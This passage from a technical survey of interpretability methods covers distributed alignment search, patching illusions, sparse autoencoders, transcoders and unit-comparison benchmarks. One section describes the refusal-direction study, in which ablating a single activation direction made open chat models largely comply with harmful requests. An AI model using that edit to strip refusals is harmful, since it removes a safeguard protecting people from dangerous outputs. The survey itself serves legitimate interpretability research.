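5. Adjust R by gradient descent until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Count how often they match. This score is the interchange intervention accuracy, which researchers should measure on new pairs of inputs.

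Multiplying by R gives the activation's k coordinates in the subspace, and multiplying by Rᵀ converts them back. The patch therefore replaces those k coordinates and leaves everything perpendicular to the subspace unchanged. If each row of R picks out a single neuron, this is ordinary activation patching of k neurons. DAS can find single neurons if they are the right unit, but it can also find combinations of neurons.

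Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear network that has two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1. It computes whether both are 1:

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q, h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, answer "true" if h1 + h2 > 1.8

Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Taking p from the source makes both inputs 1, so the answer should be "true". Patching h1 alone changes it from −0.34 to 0.60, so the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the answer is "false". With R = (0.94, 0.34), the product R·h is exactly p. Patching along R gives h = (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the answer is "true". This network has no nonlinearity after h, so h has no privileged basis.

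The network for the equality task had a nonlinearity, ReLU. DAS found a perfect match between the algorithm and the network's first layer. The best match that was aligned with individual neurons scored 0.73, and a search through groups of neurons scored 0.60, where guessing would score 0.50.

This result favours subspaces, but the search covered only groups of neighbouring neurons, even though a layer of 16 neurons has just 65,535 possible sets for a single variable. Geiger and colleagues also reported scores on the same pairs they had used to fit R.

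They found that a perfect score can be misleading too. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS located a subspace that seemed to record whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split it almost perfectly into two smaller subspaces, one for the identity of each word, which showed that the model had stored the words rather than the relation between them. They could not split the equality network's subspace for w = x in this way.

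The main disadvantages of DAS are that it requires a hypothesis, labelled pairs and training. The researcher also has to choose the number of dimensions, k, often by training separately for several values and keeping the best, as in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025). Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns k along with the rotation.

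### Patches through dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues argued that a subspace patch can change the output in the expected way even if the network doesn't normally use that subspace. Their example is a small network that copies its input x:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2·h2 + h3

The unit h1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The unit h2 could affect the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant. Only h3 carries the signal. Suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, which is the network's normal output for x = 5. The network therefore appears to represent x along this direction, but the patch left h3 unchanged and changed the output by using the variation in h1 to activate h2.

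This can easily happen in MLP activations. In GPT-2 small, the down-projection reduces 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, first in the MLP activations of layer 8 and then in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means that, on average, the model no longer preferred either name. The figures in brackets show how often it preferred the wrong one.

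| What they patched | MLP activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |

The "disconnected part" is the part that the down-projection discards in the MLP, or the part that has no effect on the name movers' queries in the residual stream. Removing it greatly weakened the MLP patch but barely affected the residual-stream patch. Patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, which suggests that the MLP does not normally pass on the order of the names. The researchers could even find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

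"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" (Makelov et al., 2023) concluded that the residual-stream direction was genuine and the MLP direction was an illusion. The residual stream is safer to patch because everything earlier layers contribute at that position has to pass through it, so no separate route bypasses the patch.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the test can reject good directions. In the small network, h3 is the obvious right answer, but part of its direction is also disconnected from the output. They removed that part, patched from 5 into 1 again, and got 1.8 instead of 5.

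This calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Makelov and colleagues rescaled it to length 1, which makes the patch formula give 5, so h3 passes. But the suspicious direction then passes too, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both candidates reduce to it. Makelov and colleagues noted that rotating the hidden layer can swap the roles of the two directions. The example illustrates the mechanism but cannot show whether the test works.

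Wu and colleagues also disagreed with Makelov and colleagues about what counts as a successful patch. They regarded 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since DAS scored about 70% in the residual stream. They argued that the percentage reduction can be misleading, because a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 is a 50% reduction in the preference but leaves the answer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues preferred the percentage reduction because several components may contribute to the same task, so one can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

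The two groups agree on the measurements and the residual-stream direction, and differ mainly on what the MLP result means. If patching a direction has a strong effect but patching the whole component containing it has none, the component may have two parts whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accepted this as an equivalent description but doubted that every MLP block between two communicating heads contains such a pair. Someone who wants to control the output may not care which description is right, but a researcher who claims that a network normally uses a subspace needs at least to compare patching the subspace with patching the whole component.

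In their reply, Wu and colleagues also looked for the order of the names in each head of layer 8 separately, and every head scored 0%. Leaving out heads 6 and 10, both S-inhibition heads in the original circuit, did the most harm, but those two together scored below 20%. Ranking heads had identified important ones but had not shown that they were sufficient.

### Maps that can align anything

R is a linear map, but Geiger and colleagues noted that an invertible nonlinear map could also work. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this more general form of DAS. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any network perfectly with any algorithm.

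The two main assumptions suggest why. If different inputs always produce different activations, a flexible enough map can recover the input from them, compute the algorithm's variables and assign each to a separate coordinate. If the later layers can produce every possible answer, the inverse map can produce activations that lead to whichever answer the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

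Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with experiments on indirect object identification. Their nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough, so the complexity of the map needed may still give some information about what a network has learned.

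The proof does not apply if the map must be linear, but that requirement assumes that networks represent concepts linearly. A linear map can also find accidental structure. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to random networks, it scored no better than chance on small ones, but its score rose as they made the hidden layer far wider than the input. Running the same search on an untrained network is therefore a useful control.

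### Difference of means and the refusal direction

A simpler way to find a direction is to average the activations on examples with a concept, average them on examples without it, and subtract:

r = μ_with − μ_without

Taking the difference of means requires labels but no training, and it can give a better direction for intervention than a classifier does. Suppose a concept adds 1 to h1, while unrelated noise adds the same random amount to h1 and h2. A classifier does best with h1 − h2 because the noise cancels, but the concept has no effect on h2. The difference of means is (1, 0), which is the change the concept makes. However, the method also picks up anything else that differs between the groups. If the examples with the concept are also longer, r may partly represent length.

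The best-known example comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published in 2024. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average residual-stream activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. This gave one candidate direction for each layer and token position they considered, and they used separate validation prompts to choose the best. With r̂ as that direction scaled to length 1, they made two interventions:

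- **Ablation** replaces h with h − (r̂·h)r̂ at every layer and position. The models then largely stopped refusing harmful requests.
- **Addition** replaces h with h + r at one layer. The models then refused harmless requests.

The ablation is equivalent to a permanent change in the weights that add to the residual stream. After this edit, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model complied with about 80% of a standard set of harmful requests without its default system prompt (a block of standing instructions) and about 23% with it. The edit had little effect on most tests of general ability but lowered scores on a test of truthfulness.

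The interventions show that one direction is enough to control refusal in many situations, but they don't rule out others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues used gradient-based search to find several such directions. Some formed cones, in which any combination of a few basic directions with positive weights also controlled refusal. They also showed that perpendicular directions need not be independent, because removing one can change how later layers respond to the other.

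Another 2025 paper, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, distinguished a model's classification of a request as harmful from its tendency to refuse. Moving activations along a harmfulness direction could make the model treat a harmless request as harmful. Moving them along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing that classification. Contrasting harmful and harmless prompts can mix the two directions, because chat models usually refuse the requests they classify as harmful.

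### Concepts arranged in a circle

Some concepts need more than one direction because of how their values relate. Mueller and colleagues cite circular representations of the days of the week and the months, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues described in 2024 in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The days lie in order around a circle in a plane, so Sunday is next to Monday, whereas on a single line they would be at opposite ends.

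If Monday is at an angle of 0 and each day adds a seventh of a turn, day number n has the coordinates

(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

On a circle of the days of the week, adding two days is the same rotation whatever the starting day. Engels and colleagues studied prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They intervened on the circle in each model and found that the models use it to work out the answer.

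Patching one coordinate of such a representation can give a meaningless result. Monday is at (1, 0) and Wednesday at about (−0.22, 0.97). If we replace only Monday's first coordinate with Wednesday's, we get (−0.22, 0), which is near the centre of the circle, in a direction halfway between Thursday and Friday. Replacing both coordinates gives Wednesday. The plane is still a linear subspace, so DAS with k = 2 could find it without the unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues warned about.

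## Dictionary features as mediators, 2023 to 2026

Distributed alignment search and difference of means both require the researcher to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only a large sample of activations, from which it learns a dictionary of features. From 2023, these dictionary features became the standard alternative to neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE's encoder, which ends in a ReLU, converts an activation vector h into a longer list of feature activations f. Its decoder turns that list into a reconstruction, ĥ = W_d·f + b_d. Each column of W_d is the direction v_i of one feature, with length 1. Apart from the constant b_d, the reconstruction ĥ is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training minimises

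L = |h − ĥ|² + λ · Σ f_i

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, the sparsity penalty, penalises the total activation used to reconstruct each vector, which in practice keeps the number of active features small. λ sets the balance between the two. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making activations smaller and directions longer.

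In the earlier example of three concepts in a plane, with directions A, B and C at 120° to one another, removing A's direction also weakened the reading of B. An SAE with no biases that has learned exactly these directions avoids this problem, because feature A is already zero when only B is active, so setting it to zero changes nothing.

The SAE does worse when B and C are both active. Then h = (−1, 0), and the encoder gives B and C an activation of 0.5 each instead of 1. The reconstruction is ĥ = (−0.5, 0), so half of the vector is missing. The missing part, ε = h − ĥ, is the SAE's error term.

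The sparsity penalty also causes a smaller error by shrinking activations. For a single concept with a strength of 1 and λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at an activation of 0.9 rather than 1. Later designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE sets activations below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

More powerful algorithms for finding sparse descriptions exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover concepts the network itself could not extract from its activations. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at separating overlapping concepts.

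### Changing a feature while the model runs

To intervene on feature j, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the model up to the chosen layer and save the activation h.
2. Encode h as f, and calculate the error ε = h − ĥ.
3. Change f_j to a new value f_j′, such as zero or its value on another prompt.
4. Decode the edited list, add ε back, and run the remaining layers.

The result is the same as replacing h with

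h + (f_j′ − f_j) · v_j

Adding ε back keeps the model behaving normally until someone changes a feature. Researchers can instead leave ε out of both the edited run and the comparison run, so that the two still differ only in the feature.

A dictionary feature therefore combines a direction with a rule for calculating how much of that direction is present, and either can be wrong. In the example with B and C both active, the direction of B is correct, but ablating the feature removes only half of B.

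### Human and automated ratings

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the MLP activations of their one-layer transformer. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature, and 98% of those that activated it strongly.

Ablating this feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When the researchers held it at its maximum value while the model continued a list of numbers, the output changed in a way that matched their description of the feature. The SAE learns from activations alone, with no information about how later parts of the network use them, so a sensible effect on the output is independent evidence that the feature is meaningful.

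The feature did not correspond to any single neuron. Its direction had weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A separately trained copy of the transformer had a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with this feature's activity.

Bricken and colleagues chose this example because it was easy to check. For a broader comparison, one of them rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored texts from the whole range of activation, not just the strongest responses. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

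Anthropic's language model Claude also wrote descriptions of features and neurons, then used each description to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were better for features. In another test, it used the descriptions to judge which words a feature or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These were neurons in the strict sense, so the comparison avoids the later objection that researchers had tested the wrong vectors. But the model was very small, and the human rater was a member of the team. The comparison also measured how easily people and Claude could describe a unit, which is a separate question from how many units it takes to explain a behaviour.

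### The agreement benchmark

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, addressed that question with subject-verb agreement. They adapted prompts from Finlayson and colleagues into four tasks:

| Structure | Example prompt | Verb forms compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is, are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes, like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | do, does |
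| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has, have |

Each prompt had a partner that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. Marks and colleagues began with Pythia-70M, the smallest Pythia model. When they published the paper in 2025, they added Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters.

They estimated every feature's indirect effect with integrated gradients and kept those above a threshold. They also kept the error terms in the circuit as separate units, because these too can carry information that the model uses. A feature at two token positions counted as two units, since it can have a different role at each. The researchers then repeated the search with what they called neurons and scored both kinds of circuit on prompts not used in the search. They evaluated only the last two thirds of each circuit, because the early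 layers mostly process specific words and the test prompts contained different words.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Units in a feature circuit that explains more than half of the behaviour | About 100 | About 500 |
| "Neurons" needed to explain half of the behaviour | About 1,500 | About 50,000 |
| Feature-circuit units to ablate to eliminate the behaviour | A few | A few |
| "Neurons" to ablate to eliminate the behaviour | Hundreds | Thousands |

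The difference is large, but two choices favour the features. An error term is a whole vector, so it can contain far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues acknowledged this was unfair and also scored the feature circuits without error terms. Removing the error terms for the attention and MLP outputs did moderate harm, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and kept the circuits from reaching full performance.

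Their other choice was to define a neuron, in a footnote, as a direction aligned with a coordinate, "not necessarily preceded by a nonlinearity". Their SAEs described attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and the examples in their appendix come from the same three places. None of these vectors has a privileged basis. The benchmark therefore showed that learned features give much smaller circuits than the coordinates of those vectors, but it did not test MLP activations. Arora and colleagues repeated it with MLP activations in 2026.

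The same problem affects the paper's human ratings. Marks and colleagues recruited raters from an online group of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety and asked them to score the interpretability of units from 0 to 100.

| How the units were chosen | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effects on agreement across a relative clause | 30.2 | 62.3 |
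| Largest effects in a classifier of professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The feature circuits suggest how the two models make verbs agree with their subjects. In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others promote matching verb forms. When a phrase separates the subject from the verb, other features detect where the phrase begins and ends, and the model carries the subject's number to the last word of the phrase. Gemma-2-2B also has features that track a noun's number until its noun phrase ends.

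To keep the work manageable, the researchers labelled small circuits of 86 units in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Each circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour by that measure.

### Removing an unwanted cue

Marks and colleagues also used features to change a model. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier learned to rely heavily on gender.

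The researchers found a feature circuit for the classifier and looked at examples of what activated each feature. They judged 55 of the 67 features in Pythia and 43 of the 46 in Gemma irrelevant to profession, and ablated them. Each figure in the table is the percentage of balanced test cases in which the classifier's answer matched the person's profession or gender. For gender, 50% is ideal.

| Method | Profession, Pythia | Gender, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Gemma |
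|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Ablate features judged irrelevant | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| The same, then retrain the classifier | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| Ablate the same number of neurons | 75.5 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 84.3 |
| Classify by similarity to 20 chosen keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 90.2 | 50.1 |

The researchers could not interpret the neurons well enough to select them by hand, so they picked the ones with the largest effects on gender. This required labelled data, which the feature method did not need. Selecting neurons this way still worked poorly, because the neurons that affected gender also helped to identify the profession. "Neuron" again has the looser meaning.

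The keyword method uses no dictionary, and on Gemma it did better than feature ablation without retraining. However, someone has to know in advance which words are relevant. The feature method lets a person discover an unwanted cue by inspecting the circuit, which is useful when nobody knows what the classifier has learned.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes what a vector contains but does not explain how an MLP block computes its output. To find how a feature before the block affects a feature after it, a researcher has to trace the effect through all of the block's neurons. Their nonlinearity makes the connection depend on the input, so a gradient measured on one prompt may not apply to another.

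A transcoder, which predicts the block's output from its input x, replaces this computation with a sparse one:

f = ReLU(W_e·x + b_e)

MLP(x) ≈ W_d·f + b_d

The nonlinearity now acts on each feature separately. If feature i in an early layer has output direction v_i and feature j in a later layer has input weights e_j, the direct connection between them is the dot product v_i · e_j. For v_i = (0.5, 1) and e_j = (2, 1), this is 2, so an activation of 3 in feature i adds 6 to the input of feature j, before its ReLU. The connection has the same strength on every prompt, apart from normalisation. Connections between different token positions also depend on the attention pattern, so researchers usually hold that pattern fixed at its values on the prompt.

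Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this idea with cross-layer transcoders. A feature in such a transcoder takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer l is

ŷ(l) = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_d(k→l) · f(k)

An ordinary set of transcoders might represent one concept with a similar feature in each of five consecutive layers. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use one feature that writes to all five layers, which makes the circuit shorter.

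The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and compared them with ordinary transcoders and with neurons. To compare the methods at different numbers of active units, they set neuron activations below a threshold to zero and varied the threshold. They measured how well each method reproduced the MLP outputs and how well the whole model performed when the approximation replaced its MLP blocks. Cross-layer transcoders did best for a given number of active units.

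This supports transcoders as compact approximations of an MLP. But keeping every neuron reproduces the MLP exactly, so neurons do worse only when the comparison limits how many can be active. An activation threshold may also be a poor way to choose neurons, since a weakly active neuron can have large output weights.

The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. To explain the model's output on a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing errors back and hold attention and normalisation fixed. The replacement's output then matches the original's exactly, and they can graph which features contributed to it. They test the graph by changing features in the original model. This test is necessary because a transcoder learns only to match the block's outputs and may do so through steps that the block does not use.

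### What the dictionary misses

Every method so far leaves an error term. In Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary, replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction. A larger dictionary with 131,072 features, 256 for every neuron, preserved 94.5%. They warned that the remainder might contain a long tail of rare concepts that would each need more features.

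In Marks and colleagues' Pythia dictionaries, errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations. Removing the residual-stream errors still did severe damage, so even a small share of the variation can matter to the output. Keeping the error terms, which circuits of neurons don't have, makes a circuit of features more accurate but leaves part of it unexplained, because nobody can describe an error term the way they can describe a feature.

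### Splitting and absorption

The features in a dictionary also depend on its size. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, in a dictionary of 512 features. They found three in the dictionary of 4,096, including one that responded mainly to single digits, and many more in a dictionary of 16,384. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

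They called this feature splitting and did not see it as a serious fault. They thought the network represents many similar concepts with similar directions, which a small dictionary summarises and a large one separates. The finer features made different predictions, which suggests the distinctions were real. After "the", a general feature for mathematical prose favoured words such as "denominator", while a narrower one for machine learning favoured "dataset" and "classifier".

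Feature splitting complicates causal measurements. Suppose a feature changes the output by 1 on every prompt, and a larger dictionary splits it into ten features, each active on a different tenth of the prompts. Each of the ten then has an average effect of 0.1. The network is the same, but a ranking by average effect would place these features much lower, and a circuit would need all ten to cover the same prompts.

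*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) described a related problem, absorption, in features that seemed to represent the first letter of a word. A feature for "starts with S" might respond to most words that start with S but not to "short", because a separate feature for "short" already encodes its first letter.

The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to combine features that occur together. Suppose the model's activation for "short" is s + w, where s represents "starts with S", w represents "short", and the two are perpendicular with length 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each has a total feature activation of 2. An SAE with a single feature in the direction of the sum, (s + w)/√2, has a total of only √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the model's activation perfectly, so training favours the second. A penalty on the number of active features would favour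 it too.

Ablating the "starts with S" feature then has no effect on "short", although the model may still use the word's first letter. Bricken and colleagues had seen similar gaps in their Arabic feature. It did not respond to the common prefix "al-" in five examples, and another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places.

Matryoshka SAEs, introduced in 2025, are designed to reduce absorption by training several nested dictionaries together. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activations on its own, so its features need to remain general.

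### Different seeds and random networks

If SAEs found the network's own concepts, two SAEs trained the same way should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that set the SAEs' starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Features also tended to differ between seeds in several layers of three language models. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at the same sparsity.

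Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but not a complete list of the features a model uses. The other 70% may still be meaningful. If a network has far more concepts than a dictionary can hold, two dictionaries could include different ones and both be right. They could also split the same concept in different ways. In either case, a circuit made of dictionary features depends partly on which dictionary the researcher used, whereas the neurons are the same for everyone who studies the model.

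Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) asked whether good scores show that a dictionary has found anything the network learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. On common measures, including automated interpretability ratings, these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs fitted to the trained models.

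One reason is that text has sparse structure, and even a random network preserves some of it. A feature that responds to every instance of one word is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control by shuffling the weights of their transformer. They found many single-token features but could not interpret most of the others. The two results are compatible if automated ratings give high scores to simple features and miss the richer ones that appear only after training.

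Testing what a feature causes should be a stricter check, since a random network has learned no use for its activations. But a successful edit does not show that the SAE had to learn the network's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) froze parts of SAEs at their random starting values. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: these SAEs performed about as well as fully trained ones on causal editing and on probing with few features. Both kinds of test benefit from two controls, a random network and a random dictionary applied to the trained network.

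### What activates a feature and what it causes

Researchers usually label a feature by the texts that activate it most and the words it directly promotes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, gives an example where these labels are misleading. Two cross-layer transcoder features responded to the word "green" and promoted words related to it. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

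The connections to later features explained the difference. The first feature connected to features for naming colours, including one that promotes saying "green". The second connected to features for the colour codes used on web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

They then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, tried to identify it. Always ranking the right feature first would give a score of 0, and guessing would give 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature. Adding the promoted words improved this only to 0.446, while adding the later features instead improved it to 0.381. With all three, it scored 0.355, still closer to guessing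 than to a perfect score.

Hoang and colleagues asked whether the same feature has the same effect in different contexts. They studied SAEs with about 65,000 features each, trained on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B after layer 12. In each context c where a feature was active, they measured

Δ(c) = logits with the feature ablated − logits with the feature present

Both runs used the SAE's reconstruction, so the difference excludes the error term. The direction of Δ(c) shows which words become more or less likely. To measure consistency, the researchers averaged the cosine between these directions over all pairs of contexts. The average is 1 if the effect always has the same direction.

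They compared two groups of features, which they called value-like and pointer-like. The value-like features help determine which country a city is in. The pointer-like features were active on at least 90% of the examples in a task that depends on the prompt, such as finding an earlier sequence of random words and copying the word that came after it.

Ablating nine of the pointer-like features in a TopK SAE reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. But of the 239 pointer-like features across all tasks and SAEs, only three had a single consistent direction of effect. Another three had effects confined to a few directions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of the patterns the method could identify.

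| Value-like features | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with enough data to analyse | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| One consistent direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Some low-dimensional pattern | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |

A copying feature would be expected to have varied effects even if it does the same job each time, because helping the model copy "apple" promotes a different word from helping it copy "car". The name movers in the indirect object circuit also promote different names on different prompts. Hoang and colleagues did not run the test on neurons or attention heads, so the result doesn't show that dictionary features are worse in this respect. It also covers only one layer of one model, with at most 64 contexts per feature.

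The result limits what a researcher can infer from a feature's label. The SAE gives each feature a fixed direction in the residual stream, but later layers can turn that direction into different changes in the output. A feature with a clear meaning and a strong effect on one prompt may therefore be a poor tool for controlling the model on another.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. If SAE features represent the model's real concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them might generalise better than one that can use any direction.

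A linear probe on the activations performed almost perfectly, even on the new kinds of request. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data well, and a classifier using a small set of features fitted it but did clearly worse than the linear probe on new requests. Training an SAE on chat conversations narrowed the gap without closing it. The team made SAEs a lower priority in its research.

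This experiment tested detection, not causal explanation, and the researchers had labels for the concept they wanted. With such labels, a probe can learn the relevant direction directly, while an SAE may split it or leave part of it in the error term. The team still considered SAEs useful for exploring what a model represents. The gender experiment is closer to that use because its researchers found the unwanted features by inspection and did not need labels that separated gender from profession.

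### Components of the weights

SAEs and transcoders both learn from a sample of activations, so what they find depends on the data as well as the network. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed dividing up the network's weights instead. They write all the weights W as a sum of components:

W = P_1 + P_2 + … + P_n

Training optimizes the components so that they add up to the original weights, only a few are necessary on any one input, and each is as simple as possible. To ablate a component P_i, a researcher subtracts it from the weights W and runs the network. A component can include weights from several layers, so it can represent a whole step of a computation and not just one direction in one layer.

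If the components add up exactly, they leave no part of the weights unexplained, which avoids one fault of activation dictionaries. But the components are still learned, so different training choices could produce different ones. Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose correct components they knew, including the model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues. The method recovered those components, but training took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. A follow-up, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), made the method more stable by using simpler components and training them to withstand random partial ablations.

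## Which unit suits which behaviour: the comparisons of 2024 to 2026

Researchers who propose a new unit usually choose their own tasks and measures, which makes results hard to compare across papers. From 2024, several groups compared different units on the same test. Their rankings still disagree, because they depend on what the researchers measured, how much labelled data each method used, and which vector in the network they examined. The studies also use "neuron" in several senses, and the largest benchmarks use it for coordinates of vectors without a privileged basis.

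### Isolating one attribute of an entity

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can find the part of a model's activation that represents one attribute of an entity and none of the others. For Paris, this could mean finding the part that represents its country but not its continent or language. The dataset covers 3,552 cities with six attributes each, as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

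They ran Llama2-7B on prompts such as "Paris is in the continent of" and patched in part of the activation from a sentence about Tokyo. If that part represents the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The same patch should not change the answer to "People in Paris speak". They combined the two requirements in one score:

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Cause is how often the chosen attribute changes as intended, and Iso is how often the other attributes stay the same. If the model answers every prompt correctly, a patch that does nothing has a Cause of 0% and an Iso of 100%, which average to 50%. An average near 50% is therefore weak evidence of success.

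The researchers patched the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name and reported results for the best layer. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream. One method, a mask, learns which coordinates to patch. The table shows percentage scores on entities and prompt wordings held out from training.

| Method | Unit | Training signal | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
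| Whole vector | All coordinates | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Directions of greatest variation | Labels, for selection only | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | Dictionary features | Labels, for selection only | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Subspace | Labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask | Coordinates | Answers that should change | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Subspace | Answers that should change | 56.5 | 57.3 |
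| Multi-task mask | Coordinates | Answers that should and shouldn't change | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Multi-task DAS | Subspace | Answers that should and shouldn't change | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The fairest comparisons are between methods with the same training signal. DAS beat the mask by 4.3 and 7.5 points, and the multi-task version of DAS beat the multi-task mask by 6.4 and 11.7. These results favour subspaces over individual coordinates. The SAE's lower score is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues chose its features with a classifier that predicted the attribute, whereas the masks and DAS learned from the effects of patching.

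The size of the unit also affects the score. Patching more dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. Multi-task DAS did well with about 4% of the dimensions.

Some pairs of attributes were hard to separate with any of the supervised methods, including country and language, and latitude and longitude. The model may represent these attributes together, in which case a better unit would not separate them. Results also depended on the layer, with Iso for the country attribute under multi-task DAS rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

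### Variables in an algorithm

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) gave several kinds of unit the same supervision in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). They trained masks to select coordinates, principal components or features from public SAEs, and compared all of these with DAS. They call any coordinate of a hidden vector a neuron, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. In most of these tests, the vector again came from the residual stream.

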